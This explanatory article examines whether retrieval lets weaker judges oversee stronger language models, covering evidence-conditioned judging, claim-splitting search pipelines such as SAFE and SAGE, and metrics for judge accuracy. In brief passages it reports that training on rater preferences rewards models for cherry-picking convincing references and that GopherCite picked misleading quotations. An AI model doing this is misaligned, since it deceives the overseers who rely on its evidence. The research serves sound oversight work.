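# Does retrieval access let weaker overseers reliably judge stronger models?

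## What does it mean to judge with or without evidence?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce far more text than people can check. Developers still need to know how much of it is right, because they compare models by the share of questions each answers correctly, consider those figures when deciding whether to release a model, and train new models on answers that a judge has marked as good. A *judge* is a person or model that reads another model's output and says whether it is correct, or which of two outputs is better. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that human review has not kept pace with the volume, so the judge is increasingly a language model.

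An *overseer* is a judge whose verdicts are used to accept or correct a model's answers, or to train the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in everyday use, the overseer is often just a user who must decide whether to believe a single model.

A *reward model* is an overseer inside the training process. The model in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. For arithmetic or code, a calculator or a compiler can supply the score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that no such check exists for open-ended medical or scientific questions. For these, developers use a language model that scores each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The scoring model can be very small. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao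 and colleagues (2026) used one with 1.7 billion parameters, and the score of the model it trained rose from 0.232 to 0.643 on a set of science rubrics. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

That dependence becomes awkward when the judge knows less than the model. The *capability gap* is the difference in knowledge or reasoning skill between the two, and human experts can already be on the weaker side of it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using solutions written by specialists as the answer key. At first the team thought Astra had got several of the problems wrong. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and in every one of these cases Astra had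 been right. With web access, it solved 49 of the 50. Had the team trusted its answer key, it would have marked correct answers wrong, and a developer who trained a model on those marks would have taught it the experts' mistakes.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise systems more capable than themselves. Its meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which focused on scarce human attention, and a 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which focused on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup as a trusted, weak judge and an untrusted, powerful model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research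 Priorities* (2026) mentions two common approaches, extra computing resources for the overseer and debate between several capable systems, and warns that neither may scale to superhuman systems. This work is still mostly research, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case of a leading lab using such a protocol in production.

### One judge, with and without the passages

A judge that lacks knowledge might compensate by looking things up. A single case from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much difference this can make. For the question-answering part of its collection, *RAGTruth* gave six language models everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages, and told them to answer from the passages alone. Two people then independently marked every stretch of each answer that contradicted the passages or went beyond them.

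In one example, an assistant was asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that it could not determine the cost from the passages. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge this reply without the passages in three separate runs, and the judge found nothing wrong each time. The reply sounds careful, and an assistant should decline to guess when information is missing. When they showed the same judge the three passages, it flagged the reply because the first passage gave a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $400 to $500.

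Expertise would not have let the judge check the reply in the runs without the passages. The reply was a claim about what those three passages contained, and even a builder who knew the price of a second floor in every town in the country would not know that. Kumar and colleagues put the point formally. Let *y* be an answer and *w* the material it had to be consistent with. Suppose that *w* never mentions cost, while another set of passages, *w′*, gives a price range. The reply "the passages do not say" is acceptable given *w* and wrong given *w′*. A judge that sees only *y* has the same input in both cases, so a single verdict for both must be wrong in one. A judge that also sees the passages can at least tell the two cases apart.

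A *closed-book judge* sees the question and the answer but no outside material. An *evidence-conditioned judge* is the same judge when it also sees search results or documents. Using the same judge keeps the effect of the evidence separate from differences in ability. In the second-floor case, the judge had even less than a closed-book judge because it saw the reply without the question, though the question would not have told it what the passages contained. Closed-book judging is common. Liu and Wang (2026) observe in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that model judges often evaluate a response just by reading it.

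Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their main judge in this example, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. All three are newer and more capable than the six models that wrote the RAGTruth answers, the best of which was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The example therefore isolates the effect of missing information. It doesn't show whether the passages would be as useful to a judge with weaker language skills than the assistant, and many other experiments on evidence also leave this open.

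A second complication is that faithfulness to the *source*, the document an output is supposed to be based on, is different from truth. Niu and colleagues counted a statement as an error if the passages did not support it, even if it might well be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Conversely, an assistant that accurately repeats a false passage is still faithful. A judge with the source can determine whether an output is faithful, but can determine whether it is true only to the extent that the source is right.

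### Four ways for evidence to arrive

Evidence can reach the judge by four routes, and the main difference between them is who does the choosing.

The judge may search for evidence itself, whether it is a person using a search engine or a model issuing queries and reading the results. Nobody with a stake in the verdict then picks the documents, which is an advantage. But the judge has to know what to look for, and it may interpret what it finds in light of what it already believes. Recchia and colleagues had people without special expertise research GPT-4's long answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

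In the second-floor case, the experimenters gave the judge the source. This approach suits summaries, translations and assistants that answer from a fixed set of files. In these tasks the source exists before the answer does, so the judge can compare the two without having to search for evidence.

Exams and benchmarks mostly use a *reference answer*, a known acceptable answer given to the judge for comparison. It lets a judge grade problems it could never have solved, but flaws in the answer key can make its grades wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to recheck questions on which automatic graders had failed every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. On three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to a defective question, a defective reference or the grader, and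 four to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key gave the same quantity as √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the team corrected the grading and dropped flawed questions, which left 116 of the original 202.

Finally, the judged model can supply its own citations. The judge then reads a few short quotations and decides whether they support the answer. This method requires the least work from the judge, but it also gives the judged model the most control over what the judge sees.

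Two teams developed this last practice to make human raters' work easier. In December 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 trained to use a text-only web browser and save extracts from the pages it visited. Paid raters compared pairs of answers with these extracts attached, so they could assess accuracy without doing the research themselves. A reward model trained on about 16,000 of these comparisons then picked the best of 64 attempts at each question. Raters preferred the chosen answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser. Three months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind presented GopherCite in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found by Google Search. Raters judged whether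 the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that all of it was true. Answers passed both tests 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% on a set that called for explanations. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, and they expected this problem to get worse as models improved. They suggested debate, with models looking for evidence on both sides, as a possible remedy. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could pick misleading quotations even from authoritative sources.

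Unless the judge is given a reference answer, it normally sees only an *evidence packet*, the limited set of passages left after search and selection. Anyone who relies on the verdict needs to know who chose those passages. If the stronger model did, a judge that knows little about the subject, and so needs the evidence, has trouble telling a fair selection from a slanted one because it does not know what is missing. A judge with firm prior beliefs faces a different problem, *knowledge conflict*, when the evidence contradicts what it learned in training. It could be wrong either to accept the evidence or to keep its belief.

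### How to score a judge

To test whether evidence improves a judge, researchers need items whose correct verdicts they already know. They take these verdicts from human annotators or an answer key, run the judge on the items, and count its right and wrong verdicts. Suppose there are ten answers, two with an error and eight without, and three judges.

| Judge | Errors found (of 2) | False positives (of 8) | Agreement with labels | Balanced accuracy |
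|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Flags four answers, including both bad ones | 2 | 2 | 80% | 0.875 |
| Flags everything | 2 | 8 | 20% | 0.50 |

A *false positive* is a correct answer that the judge flags as an error. Suppose two of ten answers contain errors. A judge that approves all ten gets eight verdicts right, and so does a judge that catches both errors but has two false positives. *Balanced accuracy* distinguishes these judges because it averages the share of bad answers flagged and the share of good answers left alone. The judge that flags four answers scores (2/2 + 6/8) / 2 = 0.875, while a judge that gives every answer the same verdict scores 0.5, which is chance level.

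*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Meta, gives another reason to prefer balanced accuracy. Suppose a judge flags a share *t* of bad answers and a share *f* of good ones. If a model's true error rate is *x*, the judge will report an error rate of *tx* + *f*(1 − *x*). The reported difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by *t* − *f*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The judge that flags four answers has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.25, so it would report a real gap of 20 points as 15. At a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the multiplier is zero and the judge reports the same error rate for every model.

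The choice of measure can decide which judge a developer picks. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 8.3% of 1,000 items were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly left 85% of the other items unflagged, while a second judge scored 57% and 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of missed violations and false alarms, so a team that must investigate every alarm by hand might reasonably choose the second judge instead. When a judge only has to say which of two answers is better, the problem mostly disappears and plain accuracy is enough, because guessing gets half of them right.

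Measuring a judge is different from using the measurement. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The two annotators of each RAGTruth answer agreed on the answer as a whole 91.8% of the time, but on which spans of text were at fault only 78.8% of the time. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared model judges with two human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that one annotator identified, and GPT-5.2 missed one. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the other annotator accepted. These count as false positives, though the paper attributes them to a stricter standard for what counts as overstated.

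## How does a judge search for evidence and reach a verdict?

A judge that searches for evidence itself often has to check an answer several paragraphs long. It can't check twenty facts with one search, so most systems split the answer into individual claims, look up each one and combine the results.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The answer | A list of claims, ideally one fact each |
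| Make self-contained | A claim and the text around it | A claim that makes sense on its own |
| Write queries | The claim, the question or both | One or more search queries |
| Retrieve | A query | A ranked list of pages or passages |
| Select | The claim and everything found so far | The evidence packet |
| Judge | The claim and the packet | Supported, refuted or not enough information |
| Combine | The verdicts on all the claims | A score, or a preference between two answers |

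Systems that judge one-sentence answers usually skip the first two steps. In the full sequence, the judging step receives only the claim and the packet, so it can't recover information lost in an earlier step.

### Splitting the answer

A statement with a true part and a false part needs two verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when its system did not split such statements, the judge tended to accept them on evidence for only one part.

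Splitting claims too finely causes the opposite problem. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Without the date and the exclusion, the claim may conflict with a correct figure for another year or another definition of France. If the claim keeps them, one wrong detail makes the whole claim wrong. TriQua therefore stores a core fact with separate qualifiers and counts each as one unit. If only the year were wrong, two of the three units would still be marked correct, whereas a system that treats the sentence as a single claim would give it zero.

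The practical difference is modest. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B judge 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, an older model. On a scale from 0 to 1, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for a system that keeps such claims whole. *VetScore* (2026), which covers long veterinary answers, reports a hand check of 120 split segments. Eleven had problems, mostly minor, and correcting them changed the affected segments' scores by 0.07 on average.

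A claim may no longer make sense alone after splitting. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Nobody can check this without knowing which film it means, so a model rewrites the claim to include the title, *The Devil's Advocate*. If the model inserts the wrong title, the judge may correctly reject a claim that the answer never made. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes avoiding this rewriting by keeping the small pieces but scoring the retrieved text against the full original claim.

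### Filling the packet: the founder of Acme

The next steps are to write search queries for each claim and collect the results into a packet. In *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026), a model writes two queries per claim to reduce the chance that the search returns only pages that confirm it. A keyword search then ranks passages by the words they share with the query, while an embedding search ranks them by comparing numerical representations of their meaning with that of the query. Hybrid search merges the two rankings.

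Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, write the procedure down compactly. Let *c* be the claim, *S* the store of passages, and *R*(*q*, *S*) the ranked list that query *q* returns. After round *t* of searching,

*U*ₜ = dedup(*U*ₜ₋₁ ∪ *R*(*q*ₜ, *S*))

*E*ₜ = select(*c*, *U*ₜ; *B*)

*U*ₜ holds every candidate found so far, without duplicates. The budget *B* limits the size of the evidence packet *E*ₜ, in their system to eight passages and 16,000 characters. The candidate pool can only grow, but the packet can lose passages because the selector starts afresh each round and a new passage can replace an old one. The judge returns a verdict *J*(*c*, *E*) on the final packet.

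Their running example is the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France." The evidence consists of three passages:

- *p*₁: Mira founded Acme.
- *p*₂: Mira was born in Alder.
- *p*₃: Alder is a city in France.

Splitting the claim doesn't help here because it already states a single fact. The judge must connect three passages to check it. Searching with the claim may well find *p*₁, which shares the word "Acme", and *p*₂, which shares "born". But *p*₃ shares only "France" with the claim, as do many other passages in a large store, so the search may miss it.

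Suppose the first search returns *p*₁, *p*₂ and a distracting passage, *d*: "Acme's founder spent every summer in France." A careful judge would say it lacks enough information, but a careless one might take *d* as support. A system that checks the packet for missing evidence before judging can run a second search, "Which country is Alder in?" That query easily finds *p*₃, so the pool now contains the whole chain.

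The judge may still not see *p*₃. If the packet holds only three passages, the selector has to drop one of the four. Because it compares each passage with the original claim, it could easily keep *d*, which mentions Acme, its founder and France, and drop *p*₃, which mentions neither Acme nor a founder. A packet of eight passages leaves more room, but each search in the system can return 40 candidates.

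One remedy is to plan the chain of queries in advance. The system first looks up who founded Acme, checks that a quotation from a source supports the answer "Mira", and puts that name into the next query. It keeps the linked passages together in the packet. This works only if every intermediate answer is valid, and with a 9-billion-parameter judge the planned version did worse than a single search. Pavlíček and colleagues took their claims from fact-checking datasets, so the judge was not evaluating a stronger model.

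### Turning verdicts into a score

The simplest score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. It can mislead because it treats every claim as equally important. In a demonstration by Fang and Mackenzie, a user asks whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The response is no, but it then gives Jupiter's density as 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and Saturn's as 0.69, which means the correct answer is yes. FactSearch extracts five claims from the response and scores it at 60%, even though the answer to the user's question is wrong.

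A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every claim passes, so a single false positive is enough to reject a correct answer. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and its errors are independent of each other, an answer with 20 claims, all correct, has only a 36% chance of passing.

The share of supported claims also favours short answers, because a model can score 100% by stating one safe fact. SAFE, a fact-checking system that Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, counters this with a target number of supported facts, *K*. If an answer contains *s* supported and *n* unsupported facts, then

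*P* = *s* / (*s* + *n*),  *R* = min(*s*/*K*, 1),  F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With *K* = 40, an answer with four supported facts and no errors scores 0.18, and one with 36 supported facts and four errors scores 0.90. Liu and colleagues point out that the choice of *K* is subjective. Someone who wanted a brief answer would choose a much smaller *K*.

### From SAFE to SAGE

SAFE follows the whole sequence in the table and adds a check that discards claims irrelevant to the question. By default it runs five Google searches per fact. Zhao and colleagues found that it took about 28 minutes and $0.49 per response when the steps ran one after another. SAFE's verdicts matched human verdicts on 84.5% of 786 facts from generated biographies. Their own system, which searches Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails, matched on 89.3%. Many of SAFE's searches returned duplicates, and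 the short extracts that Google shows under each link often lacked enough context to interpret.

Themis, from 2023, builds tool use into a reward model. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trained it to write a thought about whether it needs a tool, call the tool, read the result, explain its reasoning and finally produce a score. The training objective has two parts. The first is the usual ranking loss for reward models,

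−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋)),

where *r* is the score, *x* the question, *y*₊ the better answer, *y*₋ the worse one, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better answer pulls ahead. The second part is ordinary next-word prediction on worked examples of tool use, which teaches the model when and how to make a call.

Themis uses a small open model, Vicuna-7B, to judge answers, many of the wrong ones written by the stronger GPT-4. With seven tools available, it picked the better answer 93.3% of the time, against 75.6% for a reward model built on Vicuna-7B without tools. However, GPT-4 also wrote the tool calls and explanations that Themis learned from. Search contributed little to the gain. Accuracy on translation questions rose from 33.7% to 90.9%, but on questions that needed Google it fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. A version trained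 on Google questions alone did improve, from 65.1% to 76.1%. Search results need more interpretation than a translator's output, which is already close to the answer.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Apple and the University of Cambridge that compares two answers, first deciding whether a tool would help. A model looks at each answer and selects from a fact-checker based on SAFE, a code runner and a mathematics checker. Another model call then uses the tool results for both answers to state a preference. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides. This happened 73.9% of the time on general chat and safety questions, and at most 2.2% of the time on factual, coding and mathematics tasks. The agent improved judgments of long factual answers, but GPT-4o-mini had written those answers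 and the better judges ran on GPT-4o, a stronger model. In 9 of 30 failures that the team inspected, the agent had picked an unsuitable tool, for example by fact-checking when it should have preferred a refusal on safety grounds.

*TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) has the judge search repeatedly. The judge writes the first query from the question alone, so that the proposed answer doesn't steer the search. It summarises the top three results, then reflects on whether they support the answer, contradict it or leave something open. The reflection guides the next query. After three rounds, the judge reads its collected notes and gives a verdict of true or false. Its successor, *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), keeps this loop. For the Acme claim, the judge could note after the first round that the results don't yet show where Alder is. A weakness is that the final judge works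 from summaries written by a model, so an error in a summary can reach the verdict, whereas the judge in the system of Pavlíček and colleagues reads the source passages themselves.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a later design in which the judge searches only when it is unsure. The judge first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches and tries again, and if its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains. The team sets both thresholds on questions with known answers, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit with high probability. With a limit of 20%, a judge with 14 billion parameters settled about 45% of TriviaQA questions without searching. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. It also depends on reliable labels for the calibration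 questions, which are difficult to get when overseeing a much stronger model.

### How well SAGE agrees with people

SAGE's tests used 300 questions from each of five sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general factual questions, AmbigQA contains questions with more than one reading, HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several pages, and FreshQA contains questions about things that change. Three graduate researchers, who could see the reference answers, marked the responses to AmbigQA and HotpotQA as right or wrong. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

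| Judge | Model judged | AmbigQA, without search → SAGE | HotpotQA, without search → SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.20 → 0.64 | 0.17 → 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 → 0.91 | 0.38 → 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.26 → 0.56 |

Search helped in every pairing. Without it, judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. In the earlier TALE tests, GPT-3.5 approved 81% of its own AmbigQA answers when judging from memory and 64% when it could search. The second figure is close to the 63% counted as correct by word overlap with the reference answers.

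The top two rows look like weaker judges overseeing stronger models, but the gap in accuracy was small on these questions. By the same word-overlap measure, GPT-3.5 got 63% of AmbigQA right in the TALE tests, GPT-4o-mini 61% and Gemini 66%. The rows are therefore better evidence about a judge with unreliable memory than about one facing a model that knows far more.

Badshah and colleagues also measured how much repeated searching adds to a single search, with GPT-4o-mini judging its own answers. On AmbigQA, one plain search raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.65. Adding a summary and reflection raised it to 0.74, and three rounds raised it to 0.91. On HotpotQA, the same steps gave 0.58, 0.64 and 0.70. Perhaps surprisingly, repeated searching helped more with ambiguous questions than with those that need several facts, as the Acme claim does. A fourth round made results worse because redundant material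 filled the judge's notes. When SAGE still disagreed with the human raters, the most common reason was that the judge reasoned badly from accurate evidence, which happened in 32 of 100 cases.

### Why a verdict can change overnight

SAGE gets its search results from Serper, a paid service that supplies Google results to programs. *VistaHop* (2026) notes that Serper exposes no fixed version of the ranking model, so a researcher can't request last month's ranking. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated a set of searches after about two months. For ordinary web search, 45% of the distinct links returned appeared in both runs, which means about six in ten links recurred if the two lists were equally long.

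Switching search providers can also change the results. When Badshah and colleagues replaced Serper with Tavily and changed nothing else, SAGE's kappa on AmbigQA fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Providers can withdraw a service, too. Microsoft gave developers three months' notice that it would shut down its Bing Search APIs in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025).

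This kind of drift can look like a change in the models under test. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a model judge with live web lookups to check whether the works cited by open models existed. Partway through the study, the lookups deteriorated and the judge began failing to confirm real publications. The models would have appeared to invent more citations even if their behaviour had stayed the same. Naboulsi noticed the problem during data collection and treats the rates from that period as upper bounds.

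Search results change over time, but researchers can limit the problem by saving them. *SciHazard* (2026) excludes pages published after a cutoff date and stores every response under its exact query, so anyone can rerun the evaluation offline. However, a new judge, or a new answer to judge, will often produce a query that isn't stored, and the system then has to search the live web again. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends testing all the systems in a comparison within a short period, so that they search nearly the same web. FactSearch runs its own search software, which gives researchers control over the settings, but it still collects results from Brave, DuckDuckGo and other outside engines. Fang and Mackenzie acknowledge that its results will change over time.

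A judge can give different verdicts on the same saved evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues sent their judge 293 identical requests twice, with randomness switched off, and 20 verdicts changed. The changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy on each dataset moved by only one claim. That stability may be good enough for comparing two models, but it is less reassuring for an overseer who has to accept or reject a particular answer.

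A fixed corpus replaces the web with a set of documents that never changes. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses documents that human annotators selected and checked, including misleading ones that make the search harder. Everyone searches the same material at low cost, and because researchers know which documents contain the answer, they can tell a failed search from a failed judgment.

Using a fixed corpus makes the test less realistic. The BrowseComp-Plus corpus has 100,195 documents, and *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) argues that finding the right page among millions is a much more realistic test. When Pavlíček and colleagues moved their Wikipedia claims from stores of about 50 passages to one of 20.8 million, single-search accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points. A fixed corpus also goes out of date. One FreshQA question asks where EMNLP, a conference on language processing, takes place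 "this year". The answer was Suzhou in 2025 and Hungary in 2026, so a judge with a corpus from 2025 could reject the correct answer in 2026.

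## Which gaps between a judge and a stronger model can evidence close?

Retrieval helps a judge only if the retrieved page contains what the judge was missing. Suppose an assistant says that a patient with weak kidneys can take 500 mg of a drug twice a day. One judge lacks a fact, the maximum dose for such patients. A second lacks reasoning skill. It has the drug's label, which states the maximum, but miscalculates the patient's kidney function from a blood test. A third lacks the expertise to read the evidence. It has two official guidelines but fails to recognise that one covers only a slow-release version of the drug.

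Documents supply facts the judge is missing, and in the second-floor case one passage was enough. More documents help much less when the judge already has the right ones but can't use them. A textbook could show the kidney calculation step by step or explain how slow-release drugs differ, but the judge would have to learn the subject from it while judging.

### The judge as a hidden solver

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, treat a closed-book judge as a hidden solver that works out its own answer and accepts the other model's answer if the two match. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found similar behavior in real judges. When 15 language models judged one another's solutions without reference answers, they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare. This led to errors on hard problems, where judges that rejected a correct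 solution had made a mistake in their own solution 39.1% of the time.

Let *p* be the chance that the judge solves the question and *k* the number of possible answers. Assume the judge's mistakes are independent of the other model's and are spread evenly across the *k* − 1 wrong answers.

- When the other model is right, the judge accepts the answer if its own is right too. It therefore accepts a share *t* = *p* of right answers.
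- When the other model is wrong, the judge accepts the answer only if it has made the same mistake. It is wrong with probability 1 − *p* and lands on that particular wrong answer one time in *k* − 1, so it accepts a share *f* = (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1) of wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues measure the judge by its ROC-AUC. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the judge gives the right one the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A judge that can only accept or reject ranks the pair correctly if it accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one, and it ties if it accepts both or rejects both. So

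AUC = *t*(1 − *f*) + ½[*tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*)] = ½(1 + *t* − *f*) = ½(1 + *p* − (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1)),

which is the formula in the paper. For a judge of this kind, it's the same number as balanced accuracy.

With four options, a judge that solves 60% of questions (*p* = 0.6) has an AUC of 0.73, and one that solves 90% has an AUC of 0.93. A judge that guesses has *p* = 0.25 and an AUC of 0.5. When answers are free text, the number of possible answers, *k*, is so large that two solvers almost never make the same mistake by accident. The formula then reduces to (1 + *p*)/2, so a judge that solves 60% of questions has an AUC of 0.80.

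Retrieval helps a hidden solver by raising *p*, the share of questions it answers correctly. If a judge fails 40% of four-option questions because it lacks facts, and searching cuts its failures to 10%, its AUC rises from 0.73 to 0.93. Its AUC would stay at 0.73 if it failed those questions because it couldn't do the derivations, even if it found relevant pages.

### Errors that the judge shares

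The assumption of independent mistakes is generous. Two language models that learned from much of the same text may well fall for the same tempting wrong option. Let *ρ* be the chance that the judge's own answer matches the other model's when the other model is wrong. The formula becomes

AUC = ½(1 + *p* − *ρ*).

For the four-option judge with *p* = 0.6, independent errors mean *ρ* = 0.13. If the judge instead copied the other model's mistake whenever it was itself wrong, *ρ* would be 0.4 and the AUC would fall from 0.73 to 0.60. For a judge with *p* = 0.4, the AUC would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, which is worse than a coin toss, even though the judge solves far more questions than a guesser. A hidden solver must therefore solve more than 1 in *k* questions to be useful, but that alone is not sufficient.

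Chen and colleagues tested the formula as an upper limit, because shared errors and random noise both lower the AUC. They measured *p* by having each judge answer the questions itself. All the judges then graded answers from Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

| Questions | Judge | Share solved (*p*) | Predicted limit | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Claude Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
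| Factual, free text | Claude Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual, free text | Claude Haiku | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPQA Diamond science, 4 options | Claude Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond science, 4 options | Claude Haiku | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The limit held in four of the five cases. The exception, Haiku grading its own science answers, has two plausible explanations. One is that the answers came with reasoning, which may have helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone. It would have needed to solve about 69% of them while grading. The other is a flaw in the measurement. A judge can score above 0.5 without reading the answers, by giving high scores on easy-looking questions, where right answers are more common. Chen and colleagues removed this effect for mathematics and factual questions by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, which lowered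 Sonnet's factual score from 0.86 to 0.74. They couldn't do this for science because they had only one answer to each question.

None of these judges is clearly weaker than Haiku. The same tests also included three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which solved 26% to 42% of the science questions, compared with Haiku's 71%. When these small models judged Haiku's answers to the science questions, their AUCs were 0.47 to 0.55, which is close to chance. On factual questions their AUCs were 0.67 to 0.77, although part of that comes from spotting easy questions.

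Published benchmark scores can make a judge look better than it is. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84% when Chen and colleagues left out the questions on which it ran out of space before answering. It was 63% when they counted those as failures, and 55% on similar questions from a newer collection. The formula gives an expected AUC of 0.89 for an accuracy of 0.84, but only 0.70 for an accuracy of 0.55.

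The capability gap matters even though the stronger model's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, because a stronger model makes different mistakes. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, a 72-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o brought almost no improvement in judging strong models.

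Some developers hope to correct a poor judge statistically. They verify a small number of answers by hand, measure the judge's bias on them and adjust its verdicts on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of hand-verified answers needed to estimate the model's accuracy by more than half.

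### When checking is easier than finding

A judge can sometimes check an answer without being able to solve the question. Someone who couldn't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed one by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Chen and colleagues therefore exclude from their model any task that can be settled by outside evidence or by a quick check of units or of one step in a proof.

BrowseComp is a set of about 1,200 questions whose answers, like Sudoku solutions, are hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for a video game released in 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a later sequel and the fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub. Finding the game could mean going through hundreds of candidates, but checking a proposed answer takes only a few searches.

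Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared how often models used a search tool to find an answer and to check one, on a sample of 100 questions. GLM-4.5, an open model, used the tool 75.3 times on average to find an answer and 18.0 times to check one. For two other open models, the averages were 27.8 and 11.2 for K2, and 32.4 and 11.3 for Qwen3-2507.

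Checking existing answers also improved accuracy more than generating additional ones, with fewer tool calls. When GLM-4.5 attempted each question eight times and gave the most common answer, it got 35.7% right. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls per question and increased accuracy to 40.8%. Zeng and colleagues instead had GLM-4.5 check the answers from the original eight attempts and weighted the vote by its confidence in each. This increased accuracy to 45% with about 100 extra calls. K2 gained 5 points with about 370 additional search calls and 8 points with about 77 checking calls.

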